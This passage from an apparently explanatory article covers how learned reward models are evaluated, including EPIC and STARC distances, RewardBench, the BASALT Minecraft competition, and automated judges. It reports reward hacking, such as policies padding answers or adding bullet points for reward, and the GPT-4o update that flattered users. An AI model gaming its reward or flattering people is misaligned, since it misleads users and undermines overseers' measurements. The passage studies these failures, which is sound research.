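The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the policy it produces. For the crumbs, the brackets are 0 and 12, so by the formula the regret can be at most 12, and it is actually 10.

A low average error on the data keeps both brackets small only if the data cover what both policies do. When an episode is a single clip and neither policy does anything more than K times as often as it occurs in the data, each bracket is at most K times the average error. The robot hides crumbs in 0.5 per cent of the clips and the trained policy does so every time, so K is 200. The average error is 0.005 × 12 = 0.06, so the bound is 200 × 0.06, which is 12 again. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, K is infinite and even a very low average error gives no bound.

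A cautious algorithm can work with less data coverage. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that discounts high rewards the comparisons don't establish. The paper proves that this algorithm can compete with a target policy as long as the data cover that policy, and its lower bounds show that this condition is necessary.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines a coverage coefficient for preference data. For each reward model under consideration, it divides the average error on comparisons between the target policy's answers and a baseline policy's answers by the root-mean-square error on comparisons in the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. The definition needs a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Calculating the coefficient requires the true reward, so for a chatbot it helps to explain a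 failure but can't predict one.

### The EPIC distance

On a benchmark with a true reward, one can compare the learned reward with it directly, but subtracting one from the other is a poor method. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that two rewards that differ only in scale can be far apart even though they rank policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders.

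Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the differences that don't matter before it measures anything. Its first step removes potential-based shaping. For each transition from state s to state s′ through action a, it computes

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

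The averages are over randomly drawn actions and next states. Shaping that adds a bonus for arriving at s′ also lowers every reward for leaving s′, so the two effects cancel.

As an example, take a world with two places, a start and a goal, and γ = 1. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The learned reward is the same plus shaping, with Φ = 4 at the goal and 0 at the start:

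| Step | True reward | Learned reward | Either reward after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to start | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Start to goal | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Goal to start | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the learned reward is 5. The average learned reward is −1.5 for leaving the goal, 2.5 for leaving the start, and 0.5 overall, so the result is 5 − 1.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

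EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so those differences don't affect the distance either. In the example, the distance is 0. Without the first step, ρ would be 0.78 and the distance 0.33, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

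The scatter plots of Ibarz and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the correlation between whole-episode returns under the learned reward and under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues show that reward shaping can change this correlation to almost any value when episodes start in different states.

They also prove that a small EPIC distance D limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. As before, no transition at any time step may be more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as in the coverage distribution. The guarantee is weak in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), so with ‖R‖₂ = 1 the formula gives a tighter limit only when D is below 1 / (16K), which is about 0.06 even if K is 1. The main evidence for using EPIC therefore comes from experiments.

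### The PointMaze test

In PointMaze, a simulated mass has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and four learned ones. One reward model learned from preferences and another from the true reward's own values. The other two used AIRL, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved, and averaged the true return over nine runs:

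| Reward | Distance, random transitions | Distance, expert transitions | Distance, mixture | Jointly trained policy | New policies | New policies, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
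| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained jointly with the AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards failed badly, much as in the retraining tests on HalfCheetah. EPIC gave both rewards large distances on all three sets of transitions, so it would have exposed the problem without retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable on the transitions the original policy takes but wrong on the different ones a new policy takes early in training.

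The last row shows EPIC failing on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed for that purpose. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. On random transitions, Mirage therefore looks closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences does, but policies trained on Mirage get a return of about −30. The mixture of random and expert transitions reveals the fault, because the expert gets round the wall and the random actions then stray from the path to the goal. The researchers knew where Mirage was wrong, but someone evaluating an unfamiliar reward model can't be sure that the chosen transitions include its worst mistake.

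### What EPIC's successors repair

EPIC's averages pair states at random, so the calculation includes impossible moves, such as the mass jumping through the wall. Such moves don't appear in a reward model's training data, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) shows that these arbitrary outputs can make EPIC ineffective. It proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions and evaluates rewards only on transitions close to the training data. In simulated physical tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than earlier measures.

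Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no regret bound, and that EPIC's bound covers only the best policy for each reward, which training seldom reaches. EPIC also treats some equivalent rewards as different. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 0 for one outcome and 2 for the other gives every policy the same expected return as a reward of 1 for both.

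Their STARC metrics do. One version replaces each reward with

average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the return that some fixed policy collects from state s. It then rescales the result to a standard size and measures the remaining distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the regret for every pair of policies, and also that a large distance implies that some optimisation would cause substantial regret. In their experiments, STARC followed worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC or DARD could. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to read one version that runs from 0 to 1. Near 0, the rewards rank policies in the same order, and near 1 in the opposite order. Almost any two unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so 0.5 is a bad result, not a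 middling one.

Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance between reward functions, however large, can guarantee regret in every environment, because all policies do equally well where the agent's actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one particular environment, but evaluators must recalculate it if that environment changes, such as when a wall moves. EPIC was designed to carry over to new environments.

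### Benchmarks for language models

All these distances need the true reward, or at least a trusted substitute, so developers of language models mostly rely on preference accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six subject areas, a reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes only if the correct answer gets the highest score. Guessing gives 25 per cent. A model that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 88 per cent of the time would pass 0.88³ = 68 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, so accuracy on pairs is not comparable with a RewardBench 2 score. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model loses points on these if its scores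 for "red" and "green" differ by more than its scores for correct and wrong answers do.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models choose between answers. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model on tests of maths, coding and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

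The coverage argument helps explain why. Choosing the best of 16 answers can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the reward model's average error can grow at most sixteenfold. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and after thousands of updates a policy may mostly write answers that it almost never wrote at the start.

With reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones led to worse policies. The reward models that did worse despite high scores started from a differently fine-tuned version of the policy's base model, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise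 developers to use the top-scoring reward model's recipe to train one for their own policy, instead of downloading the top scorer. Their comparison uses the best checkpoint of each run, so it wouldn't show whether one reward model's policy collapsed later than another's.

### Similar scores, opposite outcomes

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained reward models of four sizes on the same preference data. On the first version of RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 95.2. Despite this small gap, policies trained on the two models behaved very differently. The policy trained on the smaller model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the larger model. The larger model also produced the best results on Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability, after a correction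 for length and formatting, and its policy was about 3 per cent more accurate on competition maths.

Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy. The results also depended on the training set-up, which a reward model's benchmark score doesn't measure. With the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, changing how the algorithm averages its loss and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the uncorrected Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8.

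Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper contrast between two generative reward models, which write out a justification before giving a verdict. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks, and in brackets the share of correct verdicts that came with a wrong justification:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% (40.0%) | 87.9% (20.1%) | 65.2% (36.9%) |
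| RRM-32B | 74.7% (59.0%) | 88.5% (36.7%) | 65.1% (62.4%) |

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lai and colleagues trained the same starting policy on each, with the same settings. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

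Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. In their illustration, one answer comforts a user whose presentation went badly, and the other lectures on the brain. A reward model picks the comforting answer but gives that answer's bullet points as the reason. The benchmark counts this as correct, but during training the policy can collect the same reward by adding bullet points to any answer.

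Lai and colleagues propose counting a reward model's verdict as correct only if its justification is also sound. Across their seven reward models, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The size of this gap depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Excluding it and recalculating from the published scores gives correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Still, a check should identify reward models like RRM-32B, and ordinary accuracy failed to do so.

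Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference justifications and judged whether others agreed with them. It has the lowest rate of unsound justifications in the comparison, which is unsurprising given these two roles. The method also can't score the many reward models that output only a number.

### Errors that do no harm

Preference accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors affect policy gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. This training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and generally less likely if it scores below. When the reward model misranks two answers that both score below the average, training usually makes both less likely, so the error does little harm.

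Some errors in a reward model even help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. If it is trained on these correct rewards, the policy first shifts towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

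Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers that are very improbable at the start hardly matter over a limited amount of training. The starting probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run can be ruinous in a long one. The proof is consistent with the example of the robot that hides crumbs, because the robot's policy is the one that maximises learned reward, however long it takes to find.

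Their *harm-aware accuracy* doesn't count errors that are probably harmless. It treats a comparison as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average score. Suppose the policy averages 0.5 and the preferred answer scores 0.2. If the rejected answer scores 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the rejected answer scores 0.7, both measures count an error. A reward model therefore has a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy that might train on it.

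To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models. They ran each combination three times and used another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. These results are discouraging because the test conditions were favourable. The accuracies came from the same prompts that the policies trained on, and the same gold model judged both the reward models and the policies.

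### Benchmarks that report a better match

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two competent answers, one that meets the user's personal criteria and one that ignores them. They trained policies on six reward models and compared how the policies ranked with how the reward models ranked by accuracy. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top places, their benchmark scored 0.93, while two earlier personal benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

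Over the whole ranking, the rank correlation was only 0.37. That is higher than the earlier benchmarks' 0.03 and 0.14, but with six models, two unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but the correlation still rests on only six points. The trained policies also answered the benchmark's own questions, and a judge scored them on the same personal criteria that define the pairs. Developers choosing a reward model for other questions would need evidence that the match holds on those questions and across many more than six reward models.

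## How do people judge a task that has no success criterion?

Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. They had no true return to plot, so they published videos instead. They presented two other behaviours in the same way. The running robot HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves.

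### What a video can establish

A policy trained without any information about the goal would almost never do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The video therefore shows that a policy can learn this behaviour from preferences. In one respect it is better evidence than a high score for walking, because with walking an experimenter still has to rule out that the recordings or the episode endings revealed the goal.

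A video doesn't show how reliable the policy is. A robot that lands nine flips in ten and one that lands one in ten can both produce a good clip. The video also doesn't show whether a second training run would succeed, or whether another method would have needed only 300 comparisons. It is even harder to tell from the Enduro result whether a competing method is better. Christiano and colleagues report that the car stays almost exactly level with others for a substantial part of the episode, although changes in the background confuse it.

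The same people picked the better clips during training and decided afterwards that the result looked right. If they had an odd idea of the goal, the policy would have learned it and they would have approved. This hardly matters for a backflip, which any viewer can check, but it would matter a lot for a task like "drive considerately".

### Counting the part that someone can describe

Counting the steps that meet a fixed criterion makes such results comparable. For their cart-and-pole policies, Shin and colleagues counted the pole as balanced if it was within 24 degrees of upright and the cart was in view. The number of balanced steps rose from 23 in the recordings to 111 of 200 after training, an increase far larger than the standard error of 3.4.

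The counts for their spinning policies are harder to interpret. A step counted as clockwise spinning if the cart was in view and the pole was moving clockwise at any speed, although the rater preferred it to spin as fast as possible. In the recordings, the clockwise and anticlockwise counts were 71 and 72, so the cart was in view for about 143 of the 200 steps. A policy that learned only to keep the cart in view, with the pole swinging evenly both ways, would score about 100. The clockwise policy's 128 is therefore less impressive than the rise from 71 suggests. The anticlockwise policy's 190 is much harder to explain this way.

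Once researchers use a count to choose between methods, it becomes a proxy and can fail like any hand-written reward. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings of people doing tasks in the video game Minecraft. People who built a house clicked the right mouse button about 180 times, mostly to place blocks. An agent that never clicks has surely failed, but an agent could also reach 180 clicks by scattering blocks across a field. Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring such counts during training and warn against optimising them.

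A more elaborate count can still leave out part of the task. In one of these Minecraft tasks, the player has to find a cave and end the episode while inside it. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) removed the action that ends the episode. They counted a success when an image classifier detected a cave in more than 100 consecutive frames, or five seconds. Their agent, which copies actions from the most similar moment in human recordings, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 30 per cent for three agents trained by behavioural cloning.

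This criterion no longer tests whether the agent can recognise that it has arrived. It also depends on the classifier, which was 97.9 per cent accurate on single frames. If it missed 2.1 per cent of cave frames independently, it would label 100 of them correctly only 12 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so its errors probably cluster and the real figure is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the single-frame accuracy. Malato and colleagues also checked unusual cases by eye, such as an agent digging its own cave, which the rules forbid.

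### Blind comparison in Minecraft

The cave task comes from BASALT, a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Its organisers chose tasks that they expected nobody could write a good reward function for, and asked people to compare the results. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why they chose Minecraft. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, tend to score well. Minecraft players pursue so many different goals that an agent can learn little about the intended task from the game itself.

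Besides the cave, the tasks were to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to build a pen in a village and put a pair of farm animals in it, and to build a village house. Each task came with a short description in English. The house had to match the style of the village and stand in a suitable place. The builder also had to leave the village unharmed and finish with a brief tour of the walls and roof.

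The organisers recorded every submitted agent playing in test worlds. A *seed*, the number from which Minecraft generates a world, fixes the landscape and the starting place. For each match, the organisers picked two agents and showed a rater their videos from the same seed, so neither agent had a better starting place, such as one next to a cave. The rater read the task description, watched both videos and chose the better player or a draw. In 2022 the rating form labelled the agents only as the left player and the right player.

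That year's raters were 65 workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a quiz about Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that raters had to justify each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the justifications, discarded 417 low-quality answers and kept 3,049. Reading justifications is a safer filter than dropping raters who often disagree with the majority, which would create agreement artificially.

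Each answer took about five minutes. The organisers spent $14,849 on the answers, or about $4.90 per usable answer and $870 for each of the 17 agents in the pool. In their proposal for the 2021 competition, they had estimated $100 per submission.

### How wins become ratings

The simplest summary would be the share of matches an agent wins, but that depends on its opponents. BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006. It keeps two numbers for each agent, an estimated skill m and a standard deviation s that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It also assumes that performance varies from match to match around the agent's skill, with standard deviation β. Leaving draws aside, when W beats L the update is

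c² = 2β² + s_W² + s_L²

m_W rises by v × s_W² / c, and m_L falls by v × s_L² / c

The factor v measures how surprising the result is. It is 0.8 when the two estimates are equal, smaller when the favourite wins and larger when the outsider wins. The formula is v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where t = (m_W − m_L)/c and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Both uncertainties shrink after every match.

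Agents usually start at m = 25 and s = 8.3, with β = 4.2. If agent A beats agent B, c is 13.2, A's m rises to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties drop to 7.2. If a newcomer C then beats A, the result is a mild upset, so v is 1.02. C gains 5.7 points to reach 30.7, while A loses 4.2 to return to 25.0. C's m changes more because less was known about C. The order is now C, A, B, although C and B were never compared directly.

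In Elo, the chess rating system, the loser drops exactly as many points as the winner gains, and ratings come without an uncertainty estimate. An uncertainty estimate also helps with planning, because BASALT's organisers could choose the matches that would reduce the uncertainty most.

An agent gets a separate rating for each task, and the organisers combined the four by averaging normalised scores:

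normalised score = (rating − mean rating on the task) / max(standard deviation of the ratings, 1)

The lower limit of 1 in the denominator matters when all agents perform similarly. In 2021, the normalised scores for building a house ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 would have magnified these differences elevenfold, and random variation in the raters' answers could have decided the prizes.

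### What the two competitions found

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report the scores of ten teams and a behavioural-cloning baseline. These are the top four and the baseline:

| Team | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
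| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

KAIROS won because of its waterfalls and was about average on the other tasks. Its agent combined a navigation policy learned from recordings with hand-written rules. NotYourRL did train a reward model, using automatically labelled comparisons that always ranked human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

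The 2022 pool also contained two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

| Player | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
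| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

GoUp's agent used image detectors to find its targets and scripts to do much of the building. KAIROS and KABasalt trained reward models on preferences, and both matched the baseline. UniTeam used an early version of Malato and colleagues' search method. It beat the baseline at finding caves in the human comparisons, which agrees with the later count of five-second visits.

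A competition meant to promote learning from human feedback therefore produced little evidence in favour of learned rewards. The organisers gave KAIROS and KABasalt research prizes for following the competition's intent. These agents date from 2022, so the gap between them and the human players is not evidence about current systems.

### Would the same agents win again?

Before the first competition, Shah and colleagues noted that scores would not be exactly replicable, because different raters might not give the same answers. A repeat should still give similar results, and the organisers planned to achieve this by collecting enough matches.

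The 2021 evaluation needed thousands of comparisons, and even those didn't settle the top places. Shah and colleagues accept that another evaluation could plausibly reorder the first three teams, but they consider those teams' lead over the rest large. The typical uncertainty of a single rating was about 0.7. On at least three of the four tasks, the ratings varied so little that the lower limit applied, so a normalised point there equals a rating point. If errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. The top three teams are within 0.12 of each other, and the gap of 0.50 between third and fourth place is only about one standard deviation, so the boundary between those two places is also less secure than it looks.

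During the competition, entrants and volunteers compared agents on a public leaderboard. It had too few matches to rank the agents reliably, and the final ranking was completely different.

Scores from the two years are not comparable, because a rating has meaning only within its pool. GoUp's 0.73 is close to KAIROS's winning 0.67, but including humans and a random agent widened the 2022 scale. Comparing a new agent with old ones requires putting their videos into the same matches. *BEDD* released the 2022 videos and answers for this purpose, along with the test seeds. Publishing the seeds makes comparisons repeatable but relies on developers not to train on them.

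### The same method on real robots

A real kitchen can't be reset exactly, as a simulated one can with a fixed seed. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) matches conditions only within each comparison. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm to test seven policies, each able to attempt many tasks. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The next comparison could use a different room and task.

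After each pair, the evaluator gave both policies a progress score from 0 to 100, named the better one and explained why. Evaluators often gave both the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences.

The freedom to choose tasks complicates the ratings. The Bradley–Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but a task that defeats both policies reveals little about which is better. *RoboArena* uses this formula instead:

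P(A ≻ B) = Σ_t ν_t × L(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × [1 − L(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), θ is a policy's general ability, τ_t is the difficulty of task type t, and ν_t is how common that type is. The term ψ allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at one type. In effect, the formula gives the probability that A succeeds where B fails. If A's ability is 1, B's is 0 and ψ is zero, A beats B 39 per cent of the time on a task of difficulty 0.5 and loses to it 14 per cent of the time. At difficulty 4, the figures are 5 and 2 per cent. The fitting procedure infers the task types from the preferences, so nobody has to label them.

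To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task in each of the 612 comparisons, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking by average progress score across these runs served as the correct one. The ranking from pairwise preferences matched it better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation, which ran each policy 44 times across 17 standard tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

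This test favours *RoboArena* because the pairwise answers and the "correct" ranking come from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. Still, a wide variety of tasks plausibly gives a better picture of a general-purpose robot than a small standard set.

Blinding is especially important because evaluators can earn credits to have their own policies tested. Someone who has watched a policy for months may recognise it by its movements, no matter what the server hides. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested how well the method works when evaluators deliberately give false answers.

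### A ranking has no pass mark

Every ranking has a top policy, even if none of the policies can do the task. In 2021, the best cave-finding agents clearly beat the baseline but completed the task far less often than people do. A high win rate has the same limitation. *GameGo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that people preferred computer games generated from its condensed instructions to games generated from brief requests 86.6 per cent of the time, but both sets of games could still be excellent or barely playable.

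Adding human demonstrations to the pool anchors the scores, because a competent person is the nearest equivalent of a reference policy on a task without a true reward. The two human players average 2.30 and the random agent scores −1.35, so GoUp's anchored score is (0.73 + 1.35) / (2.30 + 1.35) = 0.57, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

Ratings measure how predictably one player beats another, so the 57 per cent figure doesn't mean that GoUp is 57 per cent as good as a person. If the human won every match, any sufficiently large rating gap would fit the results about equally well, and the size of the gap would depend largely on the rating system's starting assumptions. The share of matches that an agent wins or draws against the human is easier to interpret, and it doesn't change when other agents join the pool.

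BASALT's raters also answered direct questions, such as whether each player had created a waterfall. Their answers show that GoUp made waterfalls at nearly the human rate but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the raters. It should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because its random actions do little damage.

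### How much do raters agree?

Two people can watch the same waterfalls and prefer different ones. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, the two get equal ratings, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. Having several people judge the same pairs distinguishes these cases.

The share of identical answers can mislead when draws are common. In 2021, raters declared a draw in 80 per cent of BASALT matches. Suppose two raters answer at random, with 80 per cent draws and 10 per cent for each side. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

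κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70 per cent of pairs and would agree on 66 per cent by chance, κ is (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.12, only slightly better than chance. If each rater instead calls 30 per cent of pairs draws and prefers each side in 35 per cent, chance agreement falls to 34 per cent, and the same 70 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.55.

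In 2022 the draw rate was 28 per cent for caves, 31 per cent for waterfalls and 44 per cent for both pens and houses. Milani and colleagues collected extra answers on the pen and house tasks because they had more draws. They caution that the overall fall from 80 per cent may be due to the switch to Mechanical Turk workers as well as to better agents.

The remedy for low agreement among raters depends on its cause. If raters misread the instructions, examples of good and bad performances help, and BASALT provided some. If raters want different things, more training would only hide that, and reporting results for each group is more honest. The number of raters matters as well as the number of answers. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each in 2022, so at least a third of the data reflects the preferences of about ten people.

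### When people approve of the wrong thing

Raters can agree with one another and still reward something harmful. Shah and colleagues didn't consider biased raters a major problem for a competition, where entrants are supposed to aim at the raters' judgment. They add that in real applications, someone would have to make sure the judgments reflect real-world value.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's account of 2 May, describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy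 in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial against the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

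As far as anyone can tell, the trial measured approval accurately. But approval was also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. Similarly, a gold reward model can't detect an error that it shares with its proxy.

Using evaluators who didn't supply the training preferences is a partial remedy. It protects against one group's peculiar tastes, and it would have helped with the backflips, where the same researchers supplied the preferences and judged the results. It would probably not have been enough for GPT-4o, since a fresh sample of users would have enjoyed the flattery too. Those evaluators would have needed different instructions or information. For example, a doctor can judge whether reassuring medical advice was correct, and users can say a month later whether they regret a decision the chatbot encouraged.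 Such judgments take longer to collect than a click and can still be wrong, but they don't favor an answer merely because it is pleasant to read.

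## Can an automated judge replace the people?

Human comparisons like BASALT's are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly replace the raters with an AI model that can judge in seconds. Such a judge can rank policies about as well as people do if the policies were never trained on its judgments. When a policy has been trained on them, the judge's scores can rise while the policy gets worse, and people are still needed to measure how often the judge is wrong.

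### Three forms of automated judging

A *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, can score a video of a robot. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the task instruction, the video frames, and the positions of the robot and the objects in a simulator. Gemini returned a progress score from 0 to 100 for each frame, and the episode's score was the average over the last 30 per cent of its frames.

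A language model can also read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, much as BASALT's raters did with videos. The order of the answers can affect its choice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of language models trained on rubrics, therefore presents each pair in both orders and leaves out pairs where the verdict changes.

A *rubric* replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria, which a language model checks one by one. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" and the rubric has four criteria:

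| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent medical care | 4 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs such as trouble breathing | 2 | met | met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | not met | met |
| Suggests offering more fluids | 2 | not met | met |

The usual score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of all positive weights. A harmful statement, such as recommending aspirin, can have a negative weight, which lowers the score. Answer A gets (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6, and answer B also gets (2 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.6, even though B omits the most important advice. A policy can therefore make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones.

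### Agreement with people on finished policies

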